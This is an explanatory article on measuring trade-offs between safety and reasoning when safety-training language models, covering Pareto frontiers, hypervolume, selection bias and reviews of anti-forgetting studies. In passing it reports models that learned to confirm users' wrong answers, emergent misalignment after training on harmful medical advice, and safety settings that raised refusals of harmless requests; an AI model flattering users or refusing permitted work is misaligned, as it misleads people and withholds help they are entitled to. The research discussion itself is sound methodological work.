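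Some checkpoints that improve on the original instruction on the validation set fail to do so on a separate test set. Dherin and colleagues searched for instructions in four ways and kept every checkpoint that beat the original on both axes on the validation set. Two of the searches found 11 such checkpoints each, and in both cases 10 of the 11 also beat the original on the test set. A third search, restricted to readable text, found 65, but only 31 of them also beat the original on the test set. Presumably many of the 65 were only slightly better than the original on the validation set, so a small change in score was enough to undo the improvement. The fourth search found no such checkpoints.

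Every point needs an error estimate on both axes, because one score can be far noisier than the other. For example, the best readable instruction lowered attack success by 2.96 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 4.30. Over-refusal fell by 0.82 points, but its interval ran from a fall of 9.58 to a rise of 7.94.

These intervals come from having each checkpoint answer the same test requests five times, so they leave out the variation that a new training run or a different set of requests would add. To measure the variation between training runs, the developer repeats each run with several seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples. A run that happens to train a little further will often be both safer and worse at reasoning, so the errors on the two axes are correlated. Plotting each seed as its own dot shows this correlation, which separate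 horizontal and vertical error bars would hide.

### Which points belong on the frontier?

The next step is to remove the dominated points, and the resulting frontier depends on whether validation or test scores are used. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model on the frontier in validation data can be dominated in test data. Dropping such a model from the plot overstates the method's performance, because a developer choosing by validation scores could have picked that model and got its poor test result. Dropping points by their test scores also favors methods with more submitted models, because the best models are then selected using the test data.

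Feurer and colleagues use validation data to fix the set of models, then draw two frontiers from the models' test scores. The optimistic frontier keeps the models that no other model in the set dominates. The pessimistic frontier keeps those that dominate no other model, so it shows the worst choices a developer could have made. The two frontiers coincide if the validation frontier carries over perfectly to the test data.

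They tested this on a small credit-scoring dataset by trying random settings for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). The scores below are hypervolumes, the area under a frontier, so higher is better.

| Settings tried | Validation | Optimistic test | Pessimistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
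| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Increasing the search from 200 settings to 500 improved the validation frontier, as extra search always will, but worsened the pessimistic test frontier. The practical lesson for a safety sweep is to plot the test scores of every model chosen on validation data, and to mark the dominated ones instead of deleting them.

### Steps, lines and fitted curves

Suppose method A has three frontier points, written as (safety, reasoning): (70, 60), (85, 55) and (95, 40). The most cautious way to join them is with steps. For each safety floor s, the step curve gives the best accuracy among the runs that are at least that safe:

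g(s) = max rᵢ over runs with sᵢ ≥ s.

At a floor of 90, only (95, 40) qualifies, so the curve is at 40. A straight line from (85, 55) to (95, 40) would pass through 47.5, but nobody has trained a model with that score. A run at an intermediate strength, or an average of the two models' weights, could land above or below the line.

An operator can reach the line by sending each request to one of the two models at random. With an even split, the average scores are 90 and 47.5. But the operator then has to run both models, and someone whose harmful request is refused can ask again. After three attempts, they have a 7 in 8 chance of having reached the less safe model at least once.

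*RL's Razor* fits a curve to the runs near each frontier, which smooths out some of the noise. But the curve can pass above every trained model, and beyond the safest run it is guesswork. I would always plot the individual runs along with the curve.

### Comparing floor by floor

Now suppose method B has two points, (80, 58) and (90, 50). *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) defines one set as dominating another if every point in the second is dominated by some point in the first. It adds that sets from real optimisers typically do not dominate each other. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because all five points would remain on a joint frontier.

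The step curves allow a finer comparison:

| Safety floor | Best of A | Best of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 | 60 | 58 | A by 2 |
| Above 70, up to 80 | 55 | 58 | B by 3 |
| Above 80, up to 85 | 55 | 50 | A by 5 |
| Above 85, up to 90 | 40 | 50 | B by 10 |
| Above 90, up to 95 | 40 | no run | A |

A matched-safety comparison uses a single row of this table. It is easy to understand and doesn't require deciding how many points of reasoning a point of safety is worth. However, the result depends heavily on which row is chosen, since A does better at a safety score of 85 and B does much better at 90.

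Matching to the nearest run can be worse than using a floor. At a target of 90, A's runs at 85 and 95 are equally close, but the run at 85 puts A five points ahead of B and the run at 95 puts it ten points behind. Drawing a straight line between the two runs would give A 47.5 and reduce B's lead to 2.5 points. The better fix is to train A again at strengths between those of the two runs until a run lands near 90.

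Dominance over a range of floors is a stronger claim. One step curve dominates another between 80 and 95 if it is at least as high at every floor in that range and higher at some. Any developer whose floor lies in that range should then prefer it or be indifferent. Neither A nor B dominates in this range, because each is higher at some floors. With real data, the gap should also exceed the error at each floor, and a researcher who checks many floors should expect a few to show a gap by chance.

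Ranking models by a weighted average of safety and reasoning can miss usable ones. For example, three runs might have (safety, reasoning) scores of (70, 60), (80, 48) and (95, 40). None dominates another, but no choice of weights gives the middle run the highest average, because it lies below the line between the other two. A developer who requires a safety score of at least 75 would still choose it, because it has the better reasoning score of the two runs that qualify.

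### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes a frontier as one number. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two axes, that region is a union of rectangles, each with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at a run's scores.

From a reference point of (50, 30), method A scores

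20 × 30 + 15 × 25 + 10 × 10 = 1,075,

and method B scores

30 × 28 + 10 × 20 = 1,040.

A is ahead. Measured from (65, 45), the same models give A a score of 5 × 15 + 15 × 10 = 225 and B a score of 15 × 13 + 10 × 5 = 245, so B is ahead.

The table of floors explains the reversal. Hypervolume sums the height of the step curve above the reference accuracy across all safety floors, so the difference between A and B is the sum of each row's lead times its width. With the reference point at (50, 30), the difference is 40 − 30 + 25 − 50 + 50 = 35 in A's favour. The last 50 comes from A's safest run, which is safer than any of B's. Raising the reference accuracy to 45 removes the credit for that run, because its accuracy is 40. It also halves B's lead between floors 85 and 90. Raising the reference safety to 65 reduces A's contribution from the lowest floors from 40 to 10. The difference becomes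 10 − 30 + 25 − 25 = −20, in B's favour.

Li and Yao give a similar reversal, in which the scores are 44 and 40 with one reference point but 48 and 49 with another. A common rule is to place the reference slightly beyond the worst values on the combined frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places it a tenth of the range beyond them on each axis. For A and B, that reference is (67.5, 38), which gives A a score of 330 and B a score of 370. The rule is consistent but not neutral. A's safest run has the lowest accuracy on the combined frontier, so the reference falls just below that accuracy and the run adds almost nothing to A's score.

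A reference with some practical meaning seems better, provided the researcher fixes it before seeing the results. One option is to use the starting model's safety and the chat model's accuracy before reasoning training. A run below either value has gained no safety or has lost all the accuracy that reasoning training added.

The spread of the scores also matters. Watanabe (2023) points out in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* that multiplying an axis by a constant does not change the ranking. But if one score barely varies and the reference point is far away, nearly all the differences in hypervolume come from the other score. For example, if every model in a sweep scores between 97 and 99 for safety, hypervolume from a distant reference point would mostly measure reasoning.

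If one frontier dominates another, its hypervolume is at least as large, but a larger hypervolume does not prove dominance. In Feurer and colleagues' experiment, the random forest's pessimistic hypervolume after 200 settings was higher than a linear model's optimistic one, but the linear model still had some points that the random forest did not dominate.

Other measures avoid the reference point. The epsilon indicator is the smallest number of points one method would have to gain on both scores for its frontier to cover the other's. For A and B it is 5 in each direction, a tie. Li and Yao object that this number depends on only one member of each set. Their own measure, dominance move, is the smallest total improvement that would let one set cover the other. A needs 8 points and B needs 12, which favours A slightly. This total counts a point of safety as equal to a point of reasoning, so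 it still depends on a judgement about their relative value.

### Attainment curves over several seeds

Each seed gives its own frontier, and a plot that overlays them soon becomes unreadable. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language model designs, notes that overlaid frontiers also do not show how the frontier tends to vary. If we instead average the points at each strength, a seed at (85, 55) and another at (95, 40) give (90, 47.5), which describes neither model. When a frontier bulges outwards, such averages fall inside it and make the method look worse than its runs.

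The empirical attainment function counts successes instead. For a target z, a pair of safety and reasoning scores, and frontiers F₁ to F_S from S seeds,

α(z) = (number of frontiers with a point at least as good as z on both scores) / S.

Suppose a researcher runs the full sweep with three seeds, and the best accuracies at a safety floor of 85 are 55, 50 and 35. All three sweeps attain (85, 35), two attain (85, 50) and one attains (85, 55). At this floor, the curve that at least half the sweeps attain therefore passes through 50, the median. With two axes, the median curve is the median of the step curves at every floor. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) treats the 25% and 75% curves as quartiles, and the band between them shows the middle half of the results.

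Attainment curves keep the shape of the trade-off, which hypervolume discards, and they need no reference point. They require many training runs because the full sweep of strengths must be repeated for every seed. With nine strengths and five seeds, each method takes 45 runs. Three seeds are enough for a rough median but too few to estimate quartiles well.

Bands that barely overlap suggest a real difference, but comparing them by eye is not a formal test. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a formal test that resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of checking whether two samples come from the same distribution. A significant result means the two methods' attainment functions differ somewhere, but the researcher still has to look at the curves to see where they differ and which method does better there.

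### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Imagine a method whose runs all have a true accuracy of 50%, with random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. One researcher trains 10 models and reports the best score, and another trains 80. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected largest value of n draws from a standard normal distribution as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.43 for 80. Multiplying by 2 points of noise gives

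- best of 10: 50 + 3.08 = 53.1
- best of 80: 50 + 4.85 = 54.9

The second researcher reports about 1.8 points more for the same method, from extra runs alone.

A frontier repeats this selection at every safety level. Suppose all runs have the same true safety as well as the same true accuracy, with independent errors on the two axes. If we list the runs from highest to lowest measured safety, the k-th run is on the frontier only if it has the highest measured accuracy of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of frontier points is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 2.9 for 10 runs and 5.0 for 80. A method whose runs all have the same true safety and accuracy would therefore appear to have a small trade-off curve.

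Real runs do differ, so some of the advantage of the best one is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two parts. If the true scores have standard deviation s and the independent errors have standard deviation e, the best of K measured scores overstates its true value on average by

(1 − h²) σ κ_K, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

κ_K is the expected maximum from the lookup table. When s and e are both 2 points, the best of 10 runs is expected to score 4.4 points above average, and half of that gap is real. The formula assumes normal distributions and fresh evaluation data. Errors that all the runs share, such as those from an unusually easy set of questions, do not favor any one run, so e should include only the error that differs between runs.

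Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. When the systems used 16 questions to choose versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These systems reused the same questions for many rounds, so the inflation is probably larger than in a single sweep. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the effect of over-fitting during model selection can be about as large as the differences between the algorithms being compared.

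*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the bias largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, which are common between neighbouring strengths in a sweep. Scoring the chosen runs on separate test data brings the bias close to zero, but leaves fewer questions for choosing and for scoring. Cross-fitting makes up some of that loss by choosing on one half of the data and scoring on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Even with separate test data, a method given eighty runs can find a better model than it would with ten, and only equal tuning budgets remove that advantage.

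### A developer deploys only one model

A developer could object that all this is unnecessary, because nobody deploys a frontier. If the company requires a safety score of at least 90, the only relevant question is which method reasons best at that level. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the general form of this problem, in which one risk has to stay below a fixed limit α and the developer minimises another:

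minimise R₂(λ) subject to R₁(λ) ≤ α.

For a developer in that position, the objection is right about how to compare the frontiers. A matched-safety comparison at 90 answers the question directly, while hypervolume would include results at safety floors the company will never use.

A developer who wants a safety score of 90 still has to try several protection strengths, because nobody knows in advance which one gives that score, and it differs between methods. If safety falls steadily as protection increases, the developer can avoid a full sweep by testing the middle of a nine-value grid, discarding half and repeating, which finds the right value within four runs. If safety rises and then falls, as summary quality did in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, this search can miss the best setting.

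The measured score also has to exceed the floor by a margin. Suppose the limit is a 5% attack success rate and the developer wants 95% confidence that one chosen model meets it. The model can then give at most 38 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests, or at most one to 100 requests. If the developer tries several settings and keeps whichever passes, the limit has to be even stricter, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

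Floors also differ between developers. A tutoring service for children and an internal coding tool have reasons to choose different floors, and a company may raise its own after an incident. A is the better choice for a developer whose floor is 85, and B is better for one whose floor is 90. Both developers could see this from published frontiers, but a single comparison at the other's floor would lead each to choose the wrong method.

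## What have studies found when they traced whole curves?

Several studies have varied the strength of more than one method and compared the resulting curves, but they usually measured something other than refusals and modern reasoning. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO is an early example. Its researchers trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Their 22 runs included DPO at four values of beta, from 0.05 to 5, and PPO at four target levels of KL divergence. They tested each model every 100 training steps and plotted its reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

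This design compares the methods over a range of strengths, but KL measures how much a model has changed, which may differ from how much ability it has lost. A model could change how it writes film reviews a great deal and still answer other questions as well as before. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, used similar axes, with the same limitation, to test a version of DPO that adjusts beta for each pair of answers. They trained gemma-2-2B at several starting betas and report a better trade-off than with a rival method that periodically replaces DPO's frozen copy.

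### Alignment reward against older abilities

Lin and colleagues measured the losses directly in OpenLLaMA-3B, which they trained to follow instructions and then aligned using human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Their main training method was rejection sampling, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the picks. Each of their plots has average reward on one axis and the score on one type of task on the other: common-sense questions, reading comprehension or translation from French.

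The methods had very different numbers of settings. Lin and colleagues list five strengths each for the L1 and L2 penalties, three for distillation, and four stopping points out of ten rounds of training. For LoRA, they describe only two configurations that aligned the model well, which are barely enough to trace a curve. They also tested a moving average of weights but list no settings for it. For weight averaging, they could try any number of mixtures.

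Every method reduced forgetting but gave up some reward. Weight averaging had the best frontier almost everywhere and did much better than PPO with three different KL penalties. The exception was replay, tested at five ratios, which beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation.

Averaging was tested at more settings, which helped it in the comparison but probably doesn't explain the whole result. A method tested at only three settings may look worse than it is in the gaps between them. But when one of those three points falls below the averaging curve, a tested averaged model has beaten it or come very close. Testing the weaker method at more settings wouldn't change that, though it might reveal a better point elsewhere.

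A difference in the training data is harder to dismiss, because it may have put the penalties at a disadvantage. To combine rejection sampling with the penalties, Lin and colleagues first ran it without protection and saved the best answers from each round. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers, with the penalty added. The protected models therefore learned from answers written by later versions of the model, while the averaged models used the original aligned model as their endpoint. Later studies found that this kind of secondhand data can increase forgetting.

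Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified model. Suppose two networks each solve their task with n weak features, and each feature fails with probability p. The networks have nₒ features in common. Averaging pools their features, and a more varied set is less likely to fail all at once. The benefit is larger when the two tasks are similar, and the extra benefit compared with unrelated tasks is

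F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + nₒ)) − F((1 − p)√n),

where F is a cumulative distribution function. If the networks use exactly the same features, nₒ = n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second, and the extra benefit is at its largest.

Tasks probably look most alike in a language model's early layers, which handle basics such as the meaning of words. Lin and colleagues therefore averaged only the first third of the layers and left the rest fully aligned. Some of the resulting models beat the aligned model they came from on both reward and older abilities. Giving each third of the network its own mixing ratio pushed the frontier out further than a single ratio did.

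They also tried this on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model that others had trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. On a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. The improvement seems to hold for larger models, but the gains are small, and they tested only a single setting on each model rather than repeating the full comparison.

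The reward also combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so a model can raise its score by answering ordinary questions better without refusing any more harmful ones. None of the plots shows jailbreak robustness. The older abilities are also very different from what a reasoning model does. Reading comprehension tests, for example, require a short answer from a passage, with no long solution that safety training could disrupt.

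### Supervised learning against reinforcement learning

*RL's Razor* compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, using no separate term to protect old abilities in either. A team at MIT trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They measured forgetting on six tests of general abilities, including common sense, instruction following and coding. The supervised runs learned from correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and by GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and no KL penalty.

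The team selected the runs within 2 accuracy points of each method's frontier and fitted an exponential curve to them. As the new skill improved, old abilities stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised learning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised learning came with sharp losses. In chemistry and tool use, the worst losses came only near the highest new-task scores.

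The supervised side had a much larger tuning budget:

| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 5 | 5 |
| Learning-rate schedules | 2 | 1 |
| Training lengths | 2 | 1 |
| Batch sizes | 4 | 1 |
| Updates per batch of answers | – | 2 |
| Possible combinations | 80 | 10 |

Having eighty runs rather than ten favours supervised learning, because it gives more chances of including a good setting or a lucky score. Reinforcement learning won anyway, so the number of runs cannot account for its lead. The fitted curve may slightly disadvantage supervised learning, because it passes through runs just below the frontier as well as those on it, and eighty runs are likely to include more of these lower runs. The 2-point limit keeps this effect small. A more serious concern is that the supervised grid's lowest learning rate was 0.00001. If the best trade-offs require a lower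 rate, trying more batch sizes and schedules would not find them.

The team then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting in both kinds of training. Large models were too expensive, so they used a small image network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the figure was 71%.

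The researchers attribute the remaining scatter in the language models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but KL leaves 29% of the variation unexplained, so two methods could still forget quite different amounts at the same KL. In the image experiment, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The sum of absolute changes had an R² of 0.34, and squared changes weighted by Fisher information had an R² of 0.58. EWC penalises essentially the second of these measures, so a small EWC penalty may not guarantee little forgetting.

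Their theory explains why reinforcement learning might stay close to the starting model. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct route 40% of the time, by another 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the proportions become two thirds and one third. The KL divergence from the starting model is then −ln 0.6 = 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If a supervised dataset shows only the rarer route, a model that learns the dataset perfectly has a KL divergence of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The team proves that reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the starting model under certain assumptions, which real neural networks do not fully meet.

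On this account, the source of the training answers matters more than the algorithm. To test this in the image experiment, the team chose correct labels that kept KL as low as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also tested a preference method, SimPO, on the chemistry task with answers that other models had written. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised learning, although it used both good and bad answers. DPO on ready-made pairs of safe and harmful answers uses the same kind of data, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to share reinforcement learning's advantage.

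### Does better tuning remove the gap?

Independent work first supported the finding. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. Supervised learning again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the abilities tested for forgetting included resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made little difference in most cases. The benefit seemed to come from training on the current model's own answers. Supervised learning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch.

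Chen and colleagues tried two learning rates for supervised learning on a model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting but never matched the higher rate's score on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which shares an author with *RL's Razor*, proposed a method called SDFT to avoid this trade-off. In SDFT, a copy of the model sees a worked example and guides the model on answers it writes itself. In the paper's experiments, ordinary supervised learning caused substantial forgetting on every benchmark.

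*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* challenged both results in November 2026. It revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had found that supervised learning caused the most forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised learning matched GRPO on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its old abilities. In the tool-use task from the SDFT work, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on the old ones.

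They also compared SDFT and supervised learning with a limit on the average loss across nine old abilities. This is the same idea as a matched-safety comparison, with a limit on forgetting in place of a safety floor. The table gives the largest new-task gain for Qwen2.5-7B, in points:

| New task | Method | Forgetting up to 2 points | Forgetting up to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 35.6 |
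| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam | Supervised | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| US bar exam | SDFT | 8.6 | 18.5 |

Supervised learning is ahead in chemistry at the tighter limit, and SDFT is far ahead on the bar exam at the looser one. Most of the other differences are within the variation between the three seeds. SDFT therefore has a better trade-off in at least one task, but the chemistry results alone give little reason to use it.

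These experiments used much the same chemistry and tool-use tasks as *RL's Razor*, but they used larger models and compared supervised learning on those tasks with SDFT instead of GRPO, so they are not a replication. They still weaken its broader conclusion that supervised learning gains new skills only by sacrificing old ones. No models were trained on the mathematics task in the new work, so the large gap there may well remain after better tuning.

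Lowering the learning rate can also make forgetting worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on long worked solutions for one epoch. Cutting the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 lowered its AIME24 score from 44.3% to 28.7%. Its instruction-following score, 64.2% before training, fell to 54.3% at the higher rate and 40.5% at the lower one. The lower rate was therefore worse on both tests, and a second epoch at that rate did little to restore instruction following.

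There is also evidence against the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than the supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. Its internal circuits for the old task were also better preserved. One contrary case does not refute a statistical relationship, but it does show that measuring KL divergence cannot fully replace testing the old abilities.

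How much a model forgets in supervised learning can depend on how well it matches the teacher that wrote its training solutions, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model both learned from solutions by a larger Qwen3 model, and Gemma forgot much more broadly. The supervised Qwen model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, which was outside its training, than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

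### Preserving alignment while teaching a skill

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared methods much closer to those a developer might use in safety training, but for the reverse problem of teaching a model something new without making it misaligned elsewhere. The seven methods were extra training on alignment data, a KL penalty, a penalty on changes in the hidden states, gradient projection, DPO and two variants of LoRA.

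The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting but dangerous in others. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect against this. One axis shows the share of bad medical answers, which counts as success at the task, and the other shows the share of acceptable answers to general questions.

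The KL penalty and DPO had the best trade-off curves. Mixing the alignment examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them more weight improved alignment only by worsening task performance. Results varied little between runs. Training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further.

The KL penalty's large advantage over mixing is a little surprising, because both use the same examples. The penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions, while mixing trains it to reproduce particular answers. A reader of the work pointed out that the two methods should be similar if Qwen3-8B wrote those answers itself. If another source wrote them, mixing would also pull the model towards unfamiliar wording. The choice of examples also mattered, as mixing worked better with a more varied set of safety data than with the original 300 examples.

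The other experiment trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer that was always correct and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to confirm wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. To prevent this, Azarbal and colleagues added examples that corrected false claims about capitals.

Gradient projection had the best position on this plot, but it was a single point because the team saw no obvious setting to vary. The 95% confidence intervals across six seeds were also wide, so the result supports little more than calling gradient projection a promising candidate here. The examples about capitals also failed to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors, and only corrections about divisors did so.

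A developer can also protect a model's safety before later training begins. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the strength of one such method during safety training, then fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen models on ordinary instructions. A strength of 0.2 best preserved the safety reward as fine-tuning changed the models. This study also addresses the reverse problem, in which later training erodes safety.

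### How strong does the safety training need to be?

Other sweeps vary the strength of the safety intervention. *BSO* (2026) introduces a preference method with a penalty that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. A small penalty left the model helpful but barely safer, and a penalty of 30 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. At 40 and above, harmlessness fell.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safer model's predictions into those of Llama-3.1-8B during text generation, without changing any weights. Raising the mixing weight from 0.10 to 0.50 increased refusals of harmful requests from 38.0% to 91.0%, but at 0.75 the rate was 90.4%. In one test, refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 6.7% to 24.4% by the 0.50 setting. Neither study has a reasoning axis, but they show that safety can stop improving, or get worse, well before the strength setting reaches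 its maximum.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the sweep closest to safety training for reasoning models. It varied the share of safety examples in the training data for s1.1-7B and measured reasoning accuracy and attack success. Fifty examples with written safety reasoning were enough to achieve a low attack success rate with no loss of reasoning ability.

By contrast, in Xie and colleagues' sweep on a model of the same name, reasoning accuracy fell steeply as they added DirectRefusal examples. They did the safety training after the reasoning training and used the same one-line thought for every refusal. The other sweep mixed in reasoning data, which gives the model continued practice, much like replay, and its longer safety reasoning may also be less disruptive. Because the sweeps differ in both respects, we can't separate the two effects by comparing them. Each sweep also follows one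 kind of training instead of comparing several anti-forgetting methods.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) compares supervised and reinforcement learning as safety training for reasoning models. Supervised training often lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, and models trained on the SafeChain dataset scored far below their starting accuracy. Its researchers suspect that another safety dataset, STAR-1, works well on DeepSeek's smaller models because DeepSeek-R1 generated it. This fits broader evidence that a model forgets less when the answers it is trained on resemble its own.

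### Why the rankings may not transfer

The studies of protection methods all found that stronger protection usually reduces the new behaviour. They also found little evidence that more elaborate methods work better. Weight averaging, a plain KL penalty and carefully tuned supervised learning all did well against more complicated methods. But the studies do not share a ranking, partly because they tested different methods. For example, Lin and colleagues did not test gradient projection, and Azarbal and colleagues did not test weight averaging.

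How a KL penalty ranks against other methods can depend on the data it is applied to, so a ranking should specify that data. Lin and colleagues penalised changes on the alignment prompts, where the model needed to change, and the penalty did much worse than averaging. Azarbal and colleagues penalised changes on examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep, and the penalty was among the best methods. In safety training, the equivalent of Azarbal and colleagues' penalty would apply to mathematics and science problems, not harmful questions.

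Long solutions also make reasoning easier to damage than many of the older abilities. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right solves 82% of such problems. At 99.8%, it solves only 67%. A test of short answers could easily miss a change that small, so a method that preserves reading comprehension may still let mathematical ability fall considerably. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the loss is smaller than this calculation suggests.

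Reinforcement learning's advantage may be smaller as well, because it depends on the model already doing the right thing some of the time. In the earlier example, the model was correct 60% of the time and could become fully correct with a KL of 0.51. If a reasoning model refuses only 1% of harmful requests, training it to refuse them all requires a KL of at least −ln 0.01 = 4.6 on those requests. Reinforcement learning would also have very few refusals to reward at first.

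Sun and colleagues train on supervised examples of safety reasoning before using reinforcement learning, which should help with this shortage. But even the closest solution then differs greatly from the starting model on harmful requests. Whether reasoning suffers depends on how much the change spreads to other prompts. If refusals need changes in only a few directions, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue, a model could have a large KL divergence from the starting model on harmful questions and still keep nearly all its mathematical ability.

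## What can be concluded when each method is reported at one setting?

Papers that propose an anti-forgetting method usually publish a table with one row per rival method, each tested at one strength setting. If one tested model clearly beats another on both safety and reasoning, a developer choosing between those two models needs no further runs. If each model clearly wins on one axis, the table shows two different trade-offs but not which method has the better frontier. If a gap is small enough to be chance, the table doesn't even establish which model is better on that axis.

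Even when a method is reported at one setting, a table may give three points on its trade-off curve. Most tables list the starting model and the plainly trained model, which are the endpoints of many methods' curves. Together with the reported setting between them, these are sometimes enough to judge the whole curve.

### OGPSA against merging

The May 2026 revision of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares its gradient-projection method, OGPSA, with plain safety training, weight averaging ("merging"), LoRA and replay. It reports each of these other methods at only one setting and does not state the mixing weight used for merging.

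The table shows two of the six combinations of model and training stage. Each cell gives the StrongReject score, which measures resistance to harmful requests under two jailbreak methods, followed by the IFEval score, which measures instruction following. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, supervised training | Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.59 / 67.28 | 44.83 / 64.33 |
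| Plain safety training | 97.27 / 57.12 | 95.53 / 51.94 |
| Merging | 77.34 / 63.96 | 73.44 / 60.44 |
| LoRA | 96.62 / 51.20 | 100.00 / 29.39 |
| Replay | 71.38 / 58.60 | 73.16 / 56.93 |
| OGPSA | 94.81 / 60.26 | 97.14 / 63.96 |

On Llama, plain training is the safest, merging follows instructions best, and OGPSA is between them on both scores. These results don't establish that OGPSA is better than merging. OGPSA is 17 points safer and less than 4 points worse at following instructions, but a merge with more weight on the safety-trained model would also have been safer.

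The merging curve runs from the starting model through the tested merge to the plainly trained model. If the curve bulges outwards, as these three points do, a merged model with OGPSA's safety score of 94.81 would have an IFEval score between 58.0 and 61.2. The lower bound lies on the straight line from the tested merge to the plainly trained model, and the upper bound lies on the line from the starting model through the tested merge, extended to that safety score. OGPSA's IFEval score of 60.26 falls inside this range, so we can't tell from the table which method has the better frontier at this level of safety.

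The Qwen result is much stronger because OGPSA dominates both the tested merge and the plainly trained model at the end of the merging curve. If the other merges score between their neighbours, only one with an IFEval score above 63.96 could avoid being dominated. That is within half a point of the starting model's score, so such a merge would probably have gained little safety. For Qwen, then, one setting is enough to favour OGPSA over merging at nearly any mixing weight, at least on these two tests.

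In all six combinations, no other model in the table dominates OGPSA on this pair of scores. OGPSA dominates merging in four of the six and replay in four. "Pareto-superior" would therefore be accurate for only some pairs of tested models. The revised paper avoids claiming that OGPSA is Pareto-optimal outside the settings it evaluated.

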